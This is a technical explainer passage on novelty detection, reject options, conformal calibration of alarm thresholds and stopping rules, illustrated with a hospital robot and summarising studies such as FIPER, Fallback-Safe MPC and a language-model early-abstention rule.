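The first term, *r*, measures doubt as the expected loss of the system's best answer if the input is familiar. The second term is the product of the novel-to-familiar likelihood ratio, *L*, the odds of novelty, *b*/(1 − *b*), and the loss avoided by rejecting a novel input, *A*₁ − *H*₁. The right side, *H*₀, is the loss from rejecting a familiar input.

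For each input, the proof compares the cost of answering with the cost of rejecting. Let *F* be the input's probability among familiar inputs and *N* its probability among novel ones. Answering contributes (1 − *b*)*Fr* + *bNA*₁ to the total expected cost, and rejecting contributes (1 − *b*)*FH*₀ + *bNH*₁. The system should reject when the first sum is larger. Dividing both sums by (1 − *b*)*F* and writing *L* for *N*/*F* gives the rule. If *F* is zero, the input cannot be familiar, and the system should always reject it.

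If novel inputs never occur, *b* is zero, the second term disappears and Chow's original rule remains. The robot's alarm is the opposite case, in which acting in a familiar state costs nothing, so *r* is zero. The saving from a warranted halt is 199, the odds of novelty are 1 to 999, and a needless halt costs 1. The robot should therefore halt when

199 × (1/999) × *L* > 1

which gives *L* > 5.0, the same threshold as before.

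The new term matters when acting in a familiar state can also go wrong, as when the robot meets the nurse holding a door. If going through the door has a 10% chance of causing a mishap that costs 5 units, then *r* is 0.5, and the robot needs less evidence of novelty before it halts.

| Expected loss from acting if the state is familiar | Likelihood ratio at which the robot halts | Novelty score at which it halts |
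|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| More than 1 | Any | Any |

A robot with separate alarms for doubt and novelty would make worse decisions, because it would miss cases where neither is high enough to trigger its alarm but the two together justify halting. At the door, with a novelty score of 1.5, neither alarm would go off, because the expected loss is below 1 and the score is below 1.81. But the likelihood ratio at that score is 2.7, which makes the novelty term 0.54 and the total 1.04, so calling the operator is slightly better than acting.

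The rule requires *r* and the costs to be in the same units. For designers who can't arrange that, Franc and colleagues offer two alternatives. In the first, the designer sets a minimum share of familiar inputs that the system must answer and a maximum share of novel inputs that it may answer. The second replaces that maximum with a minimum share of answered inputs that must be familiar, which requires a base rate. In both, the system minimises its selective risk on familiar inputs within the limits. The best rule still adds doubt to a multiple of the likelihood ratio, but the designer has to find the multiple and the cut-off from the limits.

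### A test of one score against two

Franc and colleagues used an artificial example to measure how much a second score can help. Each input is a single number. Inputs from three known classes follow bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3. A quarter of all inputs are novel, and these follow a narrower curve also centred on 3, so they cluster where the classifier assigns a probability of about 91% to the third class.

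Franc and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which inputs to reject. The system had to answer at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones.

| Score for rejecting | Selective risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio alone | 0.157 | 0.88 |
| Expected error plus 0.2 times the likelihood ratio | 0.143 | 0.86 |
| Expected error alone | Could not meet the limits | 0.76 |
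| Expected error and likelihood ratio, with an adjustable weight | 0.133 | 0.88 |

The likelihood ratio alone and the adjustable combination have the same AUROC, but the combination makes 24 fewer mistakes per 1,000 familiar inputs that the system answers. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on whether the system would have got the rejected familiar inputs right or wrong.

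The second row in the table shows that adding two scores isn't enough unless the weight suits the designer's limits. The fixed weight of 0.2 in that row lowered the selective risk compared with the likelihood ratio alone, but by less than the adjustable weight did.

This calculation used known distributions, so it shows what a perfectly informed designer could achieve. On real pictures, the same paper found smaller differences. When the familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and the novel ones came from the related collection CIFAR-100, classifier confidence alone gave an error rate of 0.676% on the answered pictures. A nearest-neighbour novelty score gave 0.665%, and the two together gave 0.652%. The combination made one or two fewer mistakes per 10,000 answers than either score alone. Its weight was also chosen on the same examples used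 to measure the risk, which favours the combination because it has an extra weight to adjust.

### Novel inputs that the system can handle

The combined rule treats all novel inputs as one group with an average cost. But a classifier trained on photographs may still recognise a drawing of a wheelchair, and rejecting every drawing would waste that ability.

In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested whether novelty scores can identify which unfamiliar pictures a classifier gets right. They combined nine classifiers with nine scores on 32 tasks. In each task, the test pictures came from a source or style absent from training. In one, a classifier trained on art, photographs and sketches had to recognise cartoons. It recognised all nine of the cartoons with the lowest novelty scores, but only two of the nine with the highest.

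Across the tasks, accuracy generally fell as the novelty score rose. Müller and colleagues set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar pictures fell below it, which capped false alarms at 5%. Rejecting the pictures above the cut-off improved average accuracy on the accepted ones, but in some domains the improvement didn't justify the number of rejections. Classifiers trained specially for unfamiliar domains were no more accurate on the accepted pictures than ordinary ones.

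Heng and Soh divide inputs into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, rather than into familiar and novel ones, and apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to these two groups. The best score is then the likelihood ratio between them, which is how much more probable the input is among correct answers than among wrong ones. A cartoon that the classifier can recognise belongs with the correct answers, however unusual it looks.

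By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is right equal this ratio multiplied by a constant that depends only on the classifier's overall accuracy. Rejecting the inputs with the lowest ratios therefore rejects those with the highest chance of error, as Chow's rule does, but the chance of error now includes errors on novel inputs.

The approach agrees with the combined rule of Franc and colleagues if answers to novel inputs are always wrong, all errors cost the same and all rejections cost the same. It is less suitable for the hospital robot because a ratio of right to wrong answers gives every mistake the same weight. For the robot, a mistake in a novel state costs an average of 200 units, while a misread linen label might cost only one.

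Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh (2025) looked for scores that rank inputs in the same order as the ratio would, and proved that several do under certain conditions.

| Score | Condition for giving the best order |
|---|---|
| The classifier's highest probability | It equals the true chance that the answer is right |
| The gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs | As above, and the remaining answers together are far less probable than the second |
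| Closeness to typical correct answers compared with typical wrong ones | The classifier's internal features follow a bell curve in each group |
| Closeness to the nearest correct answers compared with the nearest wrong ones | The number of examples in each group grows without limit |

Heng and Soh use these conditions to explain why the scores work, and don't require them to hold in practice. They acknowledge that neural networks often break the first condition because their stated probabilities tend to be inaccurate. They are more confident about the last two scores, and take their improved results on pictures as evidence that the conditions hold well in practice. But both scores are learned from the classifier's right and wrong answers on training data, which may be a poor guide to its mistakes in new settings.

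They then tested the scores under *covariate shift*, in which the possible answers stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a classifier has to recognise sketches or blurred photographs of the animals it knows. One test used a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, on seven image datasets. Another used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews, some of which differed from those in its training data. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage.

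| Score | CLIP, pictures | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 9.8% | 21.3% |
| Nearest correct answers compared with nearest wrong ones | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| Gap between the two highest outputs | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Both of the last two scores combined | 5.0% | 13.8% |

The second and third rows support the theory. The ordinary nearest-neighbour score measures only how close an input is to the training data. Separating right answers from wrong ones cut the average risk by about 40% on pictures and a third on reviews. But on pictures, the gap between the two highest outputs, an existing score that is much simpler to compute, already achieved most of the total improvement. On reviews, the best combination of two scores reached 13.6%, barely better than the 13.9% from the highest probability alone.

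The amount of labelled data also matters. On the standard ImageNet pictures, the combined score had an average risk of 3.98% with all the labelled pictures and 4.81% with only 0.1% of them, or roughly one for each category. The second figure is almost the same as the 4.83% for the gap alone.

The area under the curve also depends on how accurate the classifier is before it rejects anything. On the four collections that Heng and Soh used for both models, the best average area was 3.9% for EVA, the more accurate picture classifier, and 6.4% for CLIP. They therefore also report a normalised area, which is 0 if the system rejects all its mistakes before any correct answer and 1 if it does no better than rejecting at random. By this measure the two are much closer, at 0.157 for EVA and 0.187 for CLIP, so much of EVA's advantage comes from making fewer mistakes before any rejection.

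Heng and Soh left out conformal methods, which can give statistical guarantees about a system's answers, because they wanted a better ranking of inputs rather than a guaranteed error rate. They tested particular models on particular datasets, so a hospital can't assume that the same score will be best for its robot.

### When the distributions are unknown

The equivalence of the three ways to choose a cut-off and the combined rule for doubt and novelty are both theorems from 2023. They will hold for later models too, but they describe the best rule for someone who knows the relevant distributions. A real designer has to estimate them, and only experiments can show how well that works.

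Narasimhan and colleagues, who derived essentially the same combined rule, tested it in 2023 by training a small image network on CIFAR-100 and showing it equal numbers of familiar and novel pictures. They counted answering a novel picture as three times as bad as misclassifying a familiar one, and scored each rule by the area under a risk–coverage curve that included both kinds of mistake. They also tested SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies measures of confidence and novelty instead of adding them, so it generally can't match the best rule exactly.

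| Rule | House numbers as novel pictures | Textures as novel pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| SIRC with novelty score A | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with novelty score B | 0.270 | 0.355 |
| Sum of confidence and novelty score A | 0.223 | 0.241 |
| Sum of confidence and novelty score B | 0.204 | 0.461 |

Score A was the size of the network's internal features, and score B measured how far those features departed from their usual pattern. The sum using score B was the best rule in the table for house numbers and the worst for textures. In a related test by Narasimhan and colleagues, score B had an AUROC of 0.96 for house numbers but only 0.43 for textures, so for textures the combined rule gave weight to a score that was slightly worse than chance.

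The designer of a real system wouldn't know in advance whether it would meet house numbers or textures. A bad novelty score did less harm in SIRC than in the sum, so the sum, though better in theory, can be the riskier choice when nobody has tested the score on the kind of novelty the system will meet. Results also varied on ImageNet, where the sum with score B beat the other methods on five of eight collections of novel pictures but did considerably worse than confidence alone on one of the others.

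Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that more familiar data can't solve this problem, because no method that learns only from familiar examples can guarantee a rule close to the best one for every possible kind of novelty. For example, the robot's records of ordinary days are the same whether novel states have an average score of 1 or 2, but the best threshold is different. A detector trained only on those records may still work well, but that depends on an assumption about what novelty looks like.

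One remedy is to add unlabelled records from actual use, which contain some novel inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa propose a method of this kind, and so do Narasimhan and colleagues. Let *m* be the share of familiar inputs in these records, and *M* how much more probable an input is in the records than among familiar inputs alone. The likelihood ratio is then

*L* = (*M* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their method with records in which either 90% or 10% of the pictures were novel. The method often did best when the test used the same kind of novel pictures as the records, but simpler methods trained only on familiar pictures often did better when the test used a different kind.

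The formula also shows why the remedy would be difficult for the hospital. Only one in 1,000 of the robot's states is novel, so *m* is 0.999, and the robot should halt when *L* exceeds 5.0, or equivalently when *M* exceeds 1.004. If an engineer's estimate of *M* were off by 0.01, the estimate of *L* would be off by 10, twice the threshold.

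## Estimating the threshold from data

At a threshold of 3.09, the hospital robot has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% only if the scores of familiar states follow the assumed bell curve. If their standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1, the rate would be 0.5%, five times the cap. The designer can avoid assuming a curve by measuring how high the scores of familiar states go.

### From calibration scores to a threshold

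The designer needs *calibration data*, which here means familiar states that played no part in training the detector. Detectors tend to give their own training states unusually low scores, so a threshold based on those states would be too low and would cause too many halts. To cap the false-alarm rate at α with *n* calibration states, the designer takes four steps:

1. Compute the novelty score of each state.
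2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply α by *n* + 1 and round down to a whole number, *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th highest score as the threshold.

With a cap of 0.1% and 9,999 calibration states, or about a week of checks, *k* is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the robot then meets another familiar state, and nothing sets it apart from the calibration states, its score is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 0.1%. This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for any distribution of scores. The general method is called *conformal prediction*.

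The highest threshold that the data can supply is the highest calibration score. A new familiar state exceeds that score with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so a cap of α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration states, which is 19 for a cap of 5% and 999 for a cap of 0.1%. With fewer states, *k* is zero, and the agent can be sure of meeting the cap only if it never halts.

### What a single calibration set can guarantee

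The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the error rate with any one set will differ from the target. This matters to a hospital that calibrates its robot once and uses the same threshold for months.

Suppose the designer has 999 calibration states and uses the highest score as the threshold. Let *s* be the score that exactly 0.1% of familiar states exceed. The threshold is too low if all 999 calibration scores are below *s*. Each is below it with probability 0.999, so they all are with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. More than a third of designers who follow the procedure correctly will therefore exceed the cap, and about one in 20 will have a false-alarm rate above 0.3%. The average across all designers is still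 0.1% because the rest have lower rates.

A designer who wants 95% confidence in the threshold needs enough states to make that probability at most 5%:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a cap of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the designer needs 59 states. For a cap of 0.1%, it is 2,994.2, so the designer needs 2,995.

| Cap on false alarms | States needed to meet the cap on average | States needed to meet it with 95% confidence |
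|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimums, the designer has to use the highest calibration score as the threshold. More data allows a lower threshold. With 9,999 states, about ten should score above *s*, and the chance that fewer than five do is 3%. The fifth-highest score therefore meets the 0.1% cap with at least 95% confidence, while the tenth-highest meets it only on average. On the robot's bell curves, the fifth-highest score is typically about 3.29 and the tenth-highest about 3.09, so choosing the fifth-highest raises the miss rate from 86% to 90%.

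The same reasoning gives the whole range of likely false-alarm rates. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, if no two scores are equal, the false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. When the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* scores, the distribution's parameters are *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. A proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) replaces each score with its percentile among familiar states. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any detector, so the distribution depends only on *k* and *n*.

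For rare alarms, this exact calculation is a better choice than a general-purpose bound. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes a 2012 result by Vovk, who used Hoeffding's inequality to show that a calibration set is very unlikely to give an error rate much above its target. With 999 states and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows the error rate to exceed its target by almost four percentage points, which is far too loose for a cap of 0.1%. The exact calculation limits the rate to 0.3%.

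Researchers have sometimes confused the two guarantees. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that in earlier papers on conformal reject options, researchers calibrated once, in advance, but quoted error rates that were approximately right only for large calibration sets. The correct guarantee must give both a limit on the error rate and the confidence that the system will stay within it.

A threshold that meets its cap can still have a much higher false-alarm rate in some familiar conditions than in others. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) distinguishes guarantees averaged over all inputs from guarantees for a particular input. If a quarter of the robot's checks are at night, an overall rate of 0.1% could mean 0.4% at night and none by day. A separate threshold for nights would need at least 999 nighttime calibration states.

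### From decisions to episodes

A low false-alarm rate per decision can still mean frequent interruptions. Suppose an *episode* is 1,000 checks, or nearly 17 hours of work. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would give a 63% chance of at least one needless halt per episode. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designer would need a rate per decision, *f*, that satisfies

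1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives *f* ≈ 0.005%. The robot's threshold would rise to about 3.88, and it would detect only 3% of novel states.

Successive scores are rarely independent, because a corridor that looks slightly unusual to a robot's detector will probably still look that way a minute later. Even so, a 0.005% false alarm rate per check keeps the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 checks to at most 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each check. But correlated false alarms tend to fall in the same few episodes, so the threshold may be much stricter than it needs to be.

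As an extreme example, suppose the score changes only once every ten minutes. An episode then contains 100 independent scores instead of 1,000. At a threshold of 3.88, the chance of a needless halt in an episode is only 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% the hospital allows. Lowering the threshold to 3.28 would raise that chance to 5% and the share of novel states detected from 3% to 10%.

The designer can record the highest score from each familiar episode and apply the four steps to those scores. An episode contains a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the guarantee then covers whole episodes, no matter how the scores within them are related.

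This method needs at least 19 episodes to meet a 5% cap on average, or 59 to meet it with 95% confidence. Fifty-nine episodes contain 59,000 checks, and the per-decision method would need almost 60,000 independent checks. Using the highest scores therefore takes no more data and doesn't require checks within an episode to be independent.

The episodes still have to be independent, or at least interchangeable. Fifty-nine robots working in one hospital on the same day would produce 59 episodes, but all would share that day's weather, staffing and building works. Episodes in deployment also have to be as long as those in the calibration data. If shifts doubled in length, the robot would have twice as many chances to exceed the threshold, and the probability of a needless halt would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

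### FIPER: calibrating on successful runs

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, apply this approach to robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm when a robot seems about to fail. They calibrate it only on successful runs, because staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and nobody could stage every kind of failure.

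FIPER uses two scores. For the novelty score, one neural network learns from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network. Their outputs usually differ more when the robot's observations are unfamiliar. For the other score, the robot generates many possible sequences of next actions, and FIPER measures how widely they scatter. A robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so two tight clusters of actions count as less uncertain than a diffuse spread.

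FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent moments and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene that the robot knows how to handle should therefore not trigger it. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold:

- A constant threshold uses the highest score from each successful run, as in the hospital example.
- A band follows the average score over the course of a run and adds a margin wide enough to contain whole runs.
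- A time-varying threshold treats each moment in a run separately.

Either of the first two thresholds limits the chance of ever flagging a new successful run to a chosen level, provided that the run resembles the calibration runs. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds preserves this limit, because a joint alarm can't be more frequent than either alarm alone. The time-varying threshold doesn't guarantee this limit, because a run has another chance to exceed it at every moment.

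Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 50 calibration runs and 300 to 800 test runs each. They also tested it on two physical tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table, with ten calibration runs and 20 test runs each. To cause failures, they changed, for example, the size of the blocks or the chair's starting position. The results are averages over the five tasks and over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

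| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% of the maximum length |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Time-varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |

None of the thresholds kept false alarms near the average target of 5.5%. Römer and colleagues explain that their guarantee covers only runs like the calibration runs, but they deliberately changed the conditions in 1,090 of the 1,540 test runs. They also used the same successful runs to train the novelty detector and to set the thresholds, which their proof does not allow. They suggest that using more calibration runs, and keeping them separate from the training runs, might bring the false alarm rate closer to its target.

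Ten calibration runs are also too few for most of those targets. By the formula above, ten runs can't support a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or 9%, even on average. With 95% confidence, the designer could claim only that the rate is below 26%. With 50 runs, these figures fall to 2% and 6%.

Römer and colleagues use the time-varying threshold for their main results because it gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning in these tests. Flagging a third of successful runs to catch 91% of failures might be justified for a surgical robot, but in a warehouse, where a misplaced box is usually harmless, the time lost to needless checks could outweigh the harm from the failures. The 91% also covers only the failures that Römer and colleagues caused, so it may not hold for other kinds.

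### Fallback-Safe MPC: calibrating on faults

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, bound the opposite error. Their alarm must, with high probability, go off by the time a vehicle's vision system becomes unreliable. They define a *perception fault* as an error in the vehicle's estimated position or heading that is larger than its controller can tolerate.

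The controller uses *model predictive control*, or MPC, which plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step, it also keeps a fallback plan that doesn't need the camera. A drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't safely land there, so the controller lets it cross only when it can still reach a safe landing place on one side or the other. A warning before the fault is therefore enough to keep the drone safe.

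To calibrate the alarm, Sinha and colleagues run the vehicle until the first perception fault and record the novelty score at that moment. Only runs with a fault supply a score, and each supplies just one, which avoids the problem of correlated scores within a run.

Suppose the designer has *m* fault scores and sets the threshold just below the lowest. By the same ranking argument, if a new fault resembles the earlier ones, the chance that its score is lower than all of theirs is 1/(*m* + 1). Sinha and colleagues prove a slightly looser general bound, in which the chance of a missed fault is at most the chosen tolerance plus 1/(*m* + 1). Guaranteeing a total of 5% under this bound requires at least 20 runs with a fault, because with fewer the alarm would have to go off every time.

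They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but about a third of the test runs included darkness, rain, snow or another problem that made the images harder to interpret. They counted an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line as a fault.

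Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs, during which a supervisor program that knew the true position stopped the aircraft at the first fault. They then replaced the supervisor with the alarm for 900 test runs. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every tolerance they tried, and at a tolerance of 5% there were almost no false alarms. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, though it would have done so in more than 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped if the alarm had not intervened.

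The method needs far fewer runs than the network needed training images, but the runs have to include faults. In the simulation, the researchers could choose how often the weather turned bad. At the hospital, where one state in 1,000 is novel, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 states to find 20 novel ones. They couldn't inspect only the states with high scores, because the sample would then leave out the novel states that the detector misses.

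### Which error each bound covers

| | FIPER | Fallback-Safe MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Error with a bound | An alarm during a successful run | No alarm by the first perception fault |
| Calibration data | Successful runs | Runs with a fault |
| Minimum for a 5% bound on average | 19 successful runs | 20 runs with a fault |
| If there are too few | Alarm can never go off | Alarm always goes off |
| Error without a bound | Missed failures | False alarms |

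The FIPER column describes the constant threshold. Both bounds hold on average over possible calibration sets, so a designer who wants confidence in one particular threshold would need more runs.

A cap on false alarms does not limit misses. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would meet a 5% cap on false alarms but miss 95% of failures. An alarm that went off at random in 95% of runs would meet a 5% cap on misses but interrupt 95% of successful runs. Calibration can make a useless detector meet either cap but not both, so a designer who caps one error has to measure the other separately.

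The hospital could stage floods and blocked corridors to collect the novel states it needs to cap misses, but the cap would be guaranteed only for similar floods and blockages.

### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from unchanging conditions are exchangeable. If a ward is refurbished after calibration, a new case from it is not exchangeable with the calibration cases, because it could not have come before the refurbishment.

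Sinha and colleagues account for changed conditions by adding a term to their bound, the *total variation distance* between fault data in calibration and in use. This is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Suppose fog never occurred during calibration but causes 10% of faults in use, and those faults look like none of the earlier ones. The distance is then 10 percentage points, and a 5% bound on missed faults becomes 15%. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate a tight limit on this distance without further assumptions, so a designer can't use the term to find out how large the risk is.

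At the hospital, the easiest change to notice is a rise in the scores of familiar scenes. If winter light raised them all by 0.5, a robot with a threshold of 3.09 would halt needlessly about 207 times in a 30-day month instead of 43. If a greasy lens made every scene look blander and lowered all scores by 0.5, needless halts would fall to about seven a month. The robot's miss rate would rise from 86% to 94%, even though it would seem to have improved.

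The hospital should therefore monitor ordinary scores as well as alarms. The average over a day's 1,440 checks would probably reveal a shift of 0.5 in either direction long before anyone could judge the monthly total of halts. That total is still worth checking. If needless halts were independent and occurred at the permitted rate, fewer than 5% of months would have 55 or more. But halts come in clusters, so one such month is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong.

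The designer should recalibrate after any change that could affect the scores, such as a new camera, a retrained detector, a software update or a move to another building. An unexplained shift in ordinary scores is also a reason to recalibrate, but someone should check the cause first. If the lens is greasy, for example, it is better to clean it than to adjust the threshold.

Recalibrating automatically on recent scores is risky because some of the recent states will have been novel. If one state in 1,000 is novel, a set of 9,999 states contains about ten novel ones. If nobody removes them, the tenth-highest score will typically be about 3.13 instead of 3.09, which makes little difference. The threshold rises more with a better detector. If novel states had an average score of 5, they would fill most of the top ten places and raise the threshold to about 3.72, which would increase the miss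 rate from 3% to 10%. Someone should therefore look at the highest-scoring calibration states before treating them as familiar.

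## Stopping rules for agents that act many times

The hospital robot makes 1,440 decisions a day, but every threshold so far has been calculated for a single decision. This works if acting or halting for a minute doesn't affect the robot's later decisions or the losses from later halts, because future losses are then the same whether it acts or halts now. The thresholds are wrong if the robot could learn something, or miss a good opportunity to stop, by carrying on for a minute.

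### The right to stop later

An agent that acts repeatedly can carry on for now and stop later. To include this possibility, let *F*(*s*) be the value of the fallback in state *s*, *c* the cost of the next step, and *V*(*s*) the value of the state to an agent that makes the best decisions from then on. These are values, so higher is better, unlike the costs in earlier examples. If *s*′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might come next, then

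*V*(*s*) = max{*F*(*s*), E[*V*(*s*′)] − *c*}

The agent should stop when the fallback is worth more than carrying on:

*F*(*s*) > E[*V*(*s*′)] − *c*

The right-hand side includes the option to stop later, because *V*(*s*′) is itself the larger of two values. A designer can calculate *V* by working backwards from the last decision, where the one-shot rule applies because there is no later chance to stop. That gives the values needed for the decision before it, and so on back to the present.

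Suppose the robot has to deliver a drug along a corridor that may be flooded. A successful delivery is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the robot has a 50% chance of success. Calling a porter instead is worth 0.6, because the drug will arrive late. By the one-shot rule, the robot should call the porter, since 0.6 is more than 0.5.

But the robot could first drive to the corner and look at the floor, which takes time worth 0.02. The look will change its chance of success to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If the floor looks bad, it can still call the porter.

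Now suppose the corner is at the bottom of a ramp that the robot can't climb. Once the robot has gone down, a porter would have to retrieve it before delivering the drug, so a call would be worth only 0.2.

| Result of the look | Probability | Value if the robot can turn back | Value if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success rises to 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 (carry on) | 0.9 (carry on) |
| Chance of success falls to 0.1 | 50% | 0.6 (call) | 0.2 (call) |
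| **Average, less 0.02 for the look** | | **0.73** | **0.53** |

If the robot can turn back, it should look first, because looking first is worth 0.73 and calling the porter now is worth 0.6. The extra 0.13 is the *value of waiting*. It comes entirely from being able to respond differently to good and bad news, so a look that couldn't change the decision would just lose 0.02. If the robot can't turn back, it should call the porter now. Looking first and calling now are equally good when a later call is worth 0.34.

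### Why the threshold varies with the state

With the one-shot rule, the robot calls the porter whenever its chance of success is below 0.6. The sequential rule gives a different threshold for each situation, even if the chance of success and the present value of a call are the same. To calculate these thresholds, suppose the look is right nine times in ten, whether or not the corridor is passable, and the robot can look only once.

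| Situation | Call the porter | Look first | Carry on without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look available | Below 0.60 | | Above 0.60 |
| Robot can turn back after looking | Below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| Robot can't turn back after looking | Below 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.62 | Above 0.62 |

When the look is reversible, the robot should call at once only if its chance of success is below 0.19. When the look is irreversible, the threshold is almost the same as it would be without a look.

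The number of looks left also matters. Suppose the robot has looked once and now has a 0.9 chance of success. With one more look available, it should carry on without looking again, because another look would be worth 0.898, slightly less than the 0.9 from carrying on. With two more available, looking again is worth 0.921. A bad result would return the chance of success to 0.5, but the robot could then use its last look, which raises the value of its position from 0.6 to 0.73. A designer who plans only one step ahead would miss this benefit. The calculation also assumes that the looks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the same dirty camera takes all of them.

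The same reasoning applies to thresholds on the novelty score. Suppose a halt costs 1 unit in a corridor but 30 in a lift, because patients have to wait for another one. If halting would prevent all 200 units of damage and the robot will have no later chance to prevent them, it should halt in the corridor when the probability of novelty exceeds 0.5%, but in the lift only when it exceeds 15%. The corresponding thresholds on the score are 1.81 in the corridor and 3.59 in the lift.

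If all the danger lies beyond the lift door, the robot loses nothing by approaching the door and taking another reading before it decides whether to call. The robot should halt most readily at the door, because that is its last chance to do so with little loss. The drone controller described earlier applies the same principle by letting the drone cross a road only if a safe landing place will remain within reach.

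Some steps are irreversible only for the agent. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) study robots that learn by trial and error and can get into states they need outside help to leave, such as when an arm pushes an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid these states, and asks for help if the robot enters one. A person can put the object back, so the step lowers the value of the fallback by roughly the price of that person's time. But nobody can undo giving a fatal dose to the wrong patient, so asking for help afterwards is worth much less.

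### Stopping a language model in mid-answer

Language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the answer may still be wrong. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, propose a rule for ending such reasoning early. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and giving up earns a fixed *abstention reward*, *r*, which represents the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives up if

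*V*ₜ < *r*

Here *V*ₜ is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues to the end. This leaves out the option to stop later, so the rule amounts to applying the one-shot rule at every token. In the flooded corridor, the robot would call the porter immediately under this rule, since 0.5 is less than 0.6.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are exact, their rule never does worse than letting the model finish every answer, or than deciding from the question alone. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed token, *k*, and decides there. Their bound on this loss is a *recovery term*:

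E[max(*V* − *r*, 0), if the rule has already stopped]

where *V* is the chance of success that the model would have had at token *k*. In the corridor, the rule stops before the look, and half the time the look would have raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The recovery term is therefore 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 0.15. This is exactly what the robot loses by not taking a free look, which would be worth 0.75. The term is zero if an answer that has fallen below the threshold never recovers, but language models do sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

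The rewards in this framework don't penalize the model for each token it generates, so as long as the fallback keeps its value, the model can't lose by finishing its answer before deciding whether to submit it. The reason to stop early is to save computation, and a complete stopping rule would subtract a penalty for computation at every step.

Another of their results shows that early stopping can gain only a little without that charge. The rule stops as soon as the chance of success falls below *r*, when giving up and carrying on are worth nearly the same. Each stop therefore gains at most as much as a single token can change the chance of success, except when the model gives up before writing anything. If no token changes that chance by more than 0.05, abandoning 40% of answers partway through raises the average reward by at most 0.02.

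Davidov and colleagues also derive a condition for the best policy that does account for later chances to stop, and they say their simpler rule satisfies it. But in their appendix, they check this by assigning no value to anything after the rule has stopped, whereas the condition depends on what continuing would have been worth. In the corridor, a free look is worth 0.75, so the best policy wouldn't stop there.

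### Why the optimality result doesn't extend to most agents

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the underlying model is optimal at answering without giving up. The proof depends on text generation having no random transitions, since the next state is always the old text plus the token the model chose. An ideal model can therefore choose, with certainty, the continuation that earns the highest reward, and the first step of the proof sets the value of each state equal to that reward.

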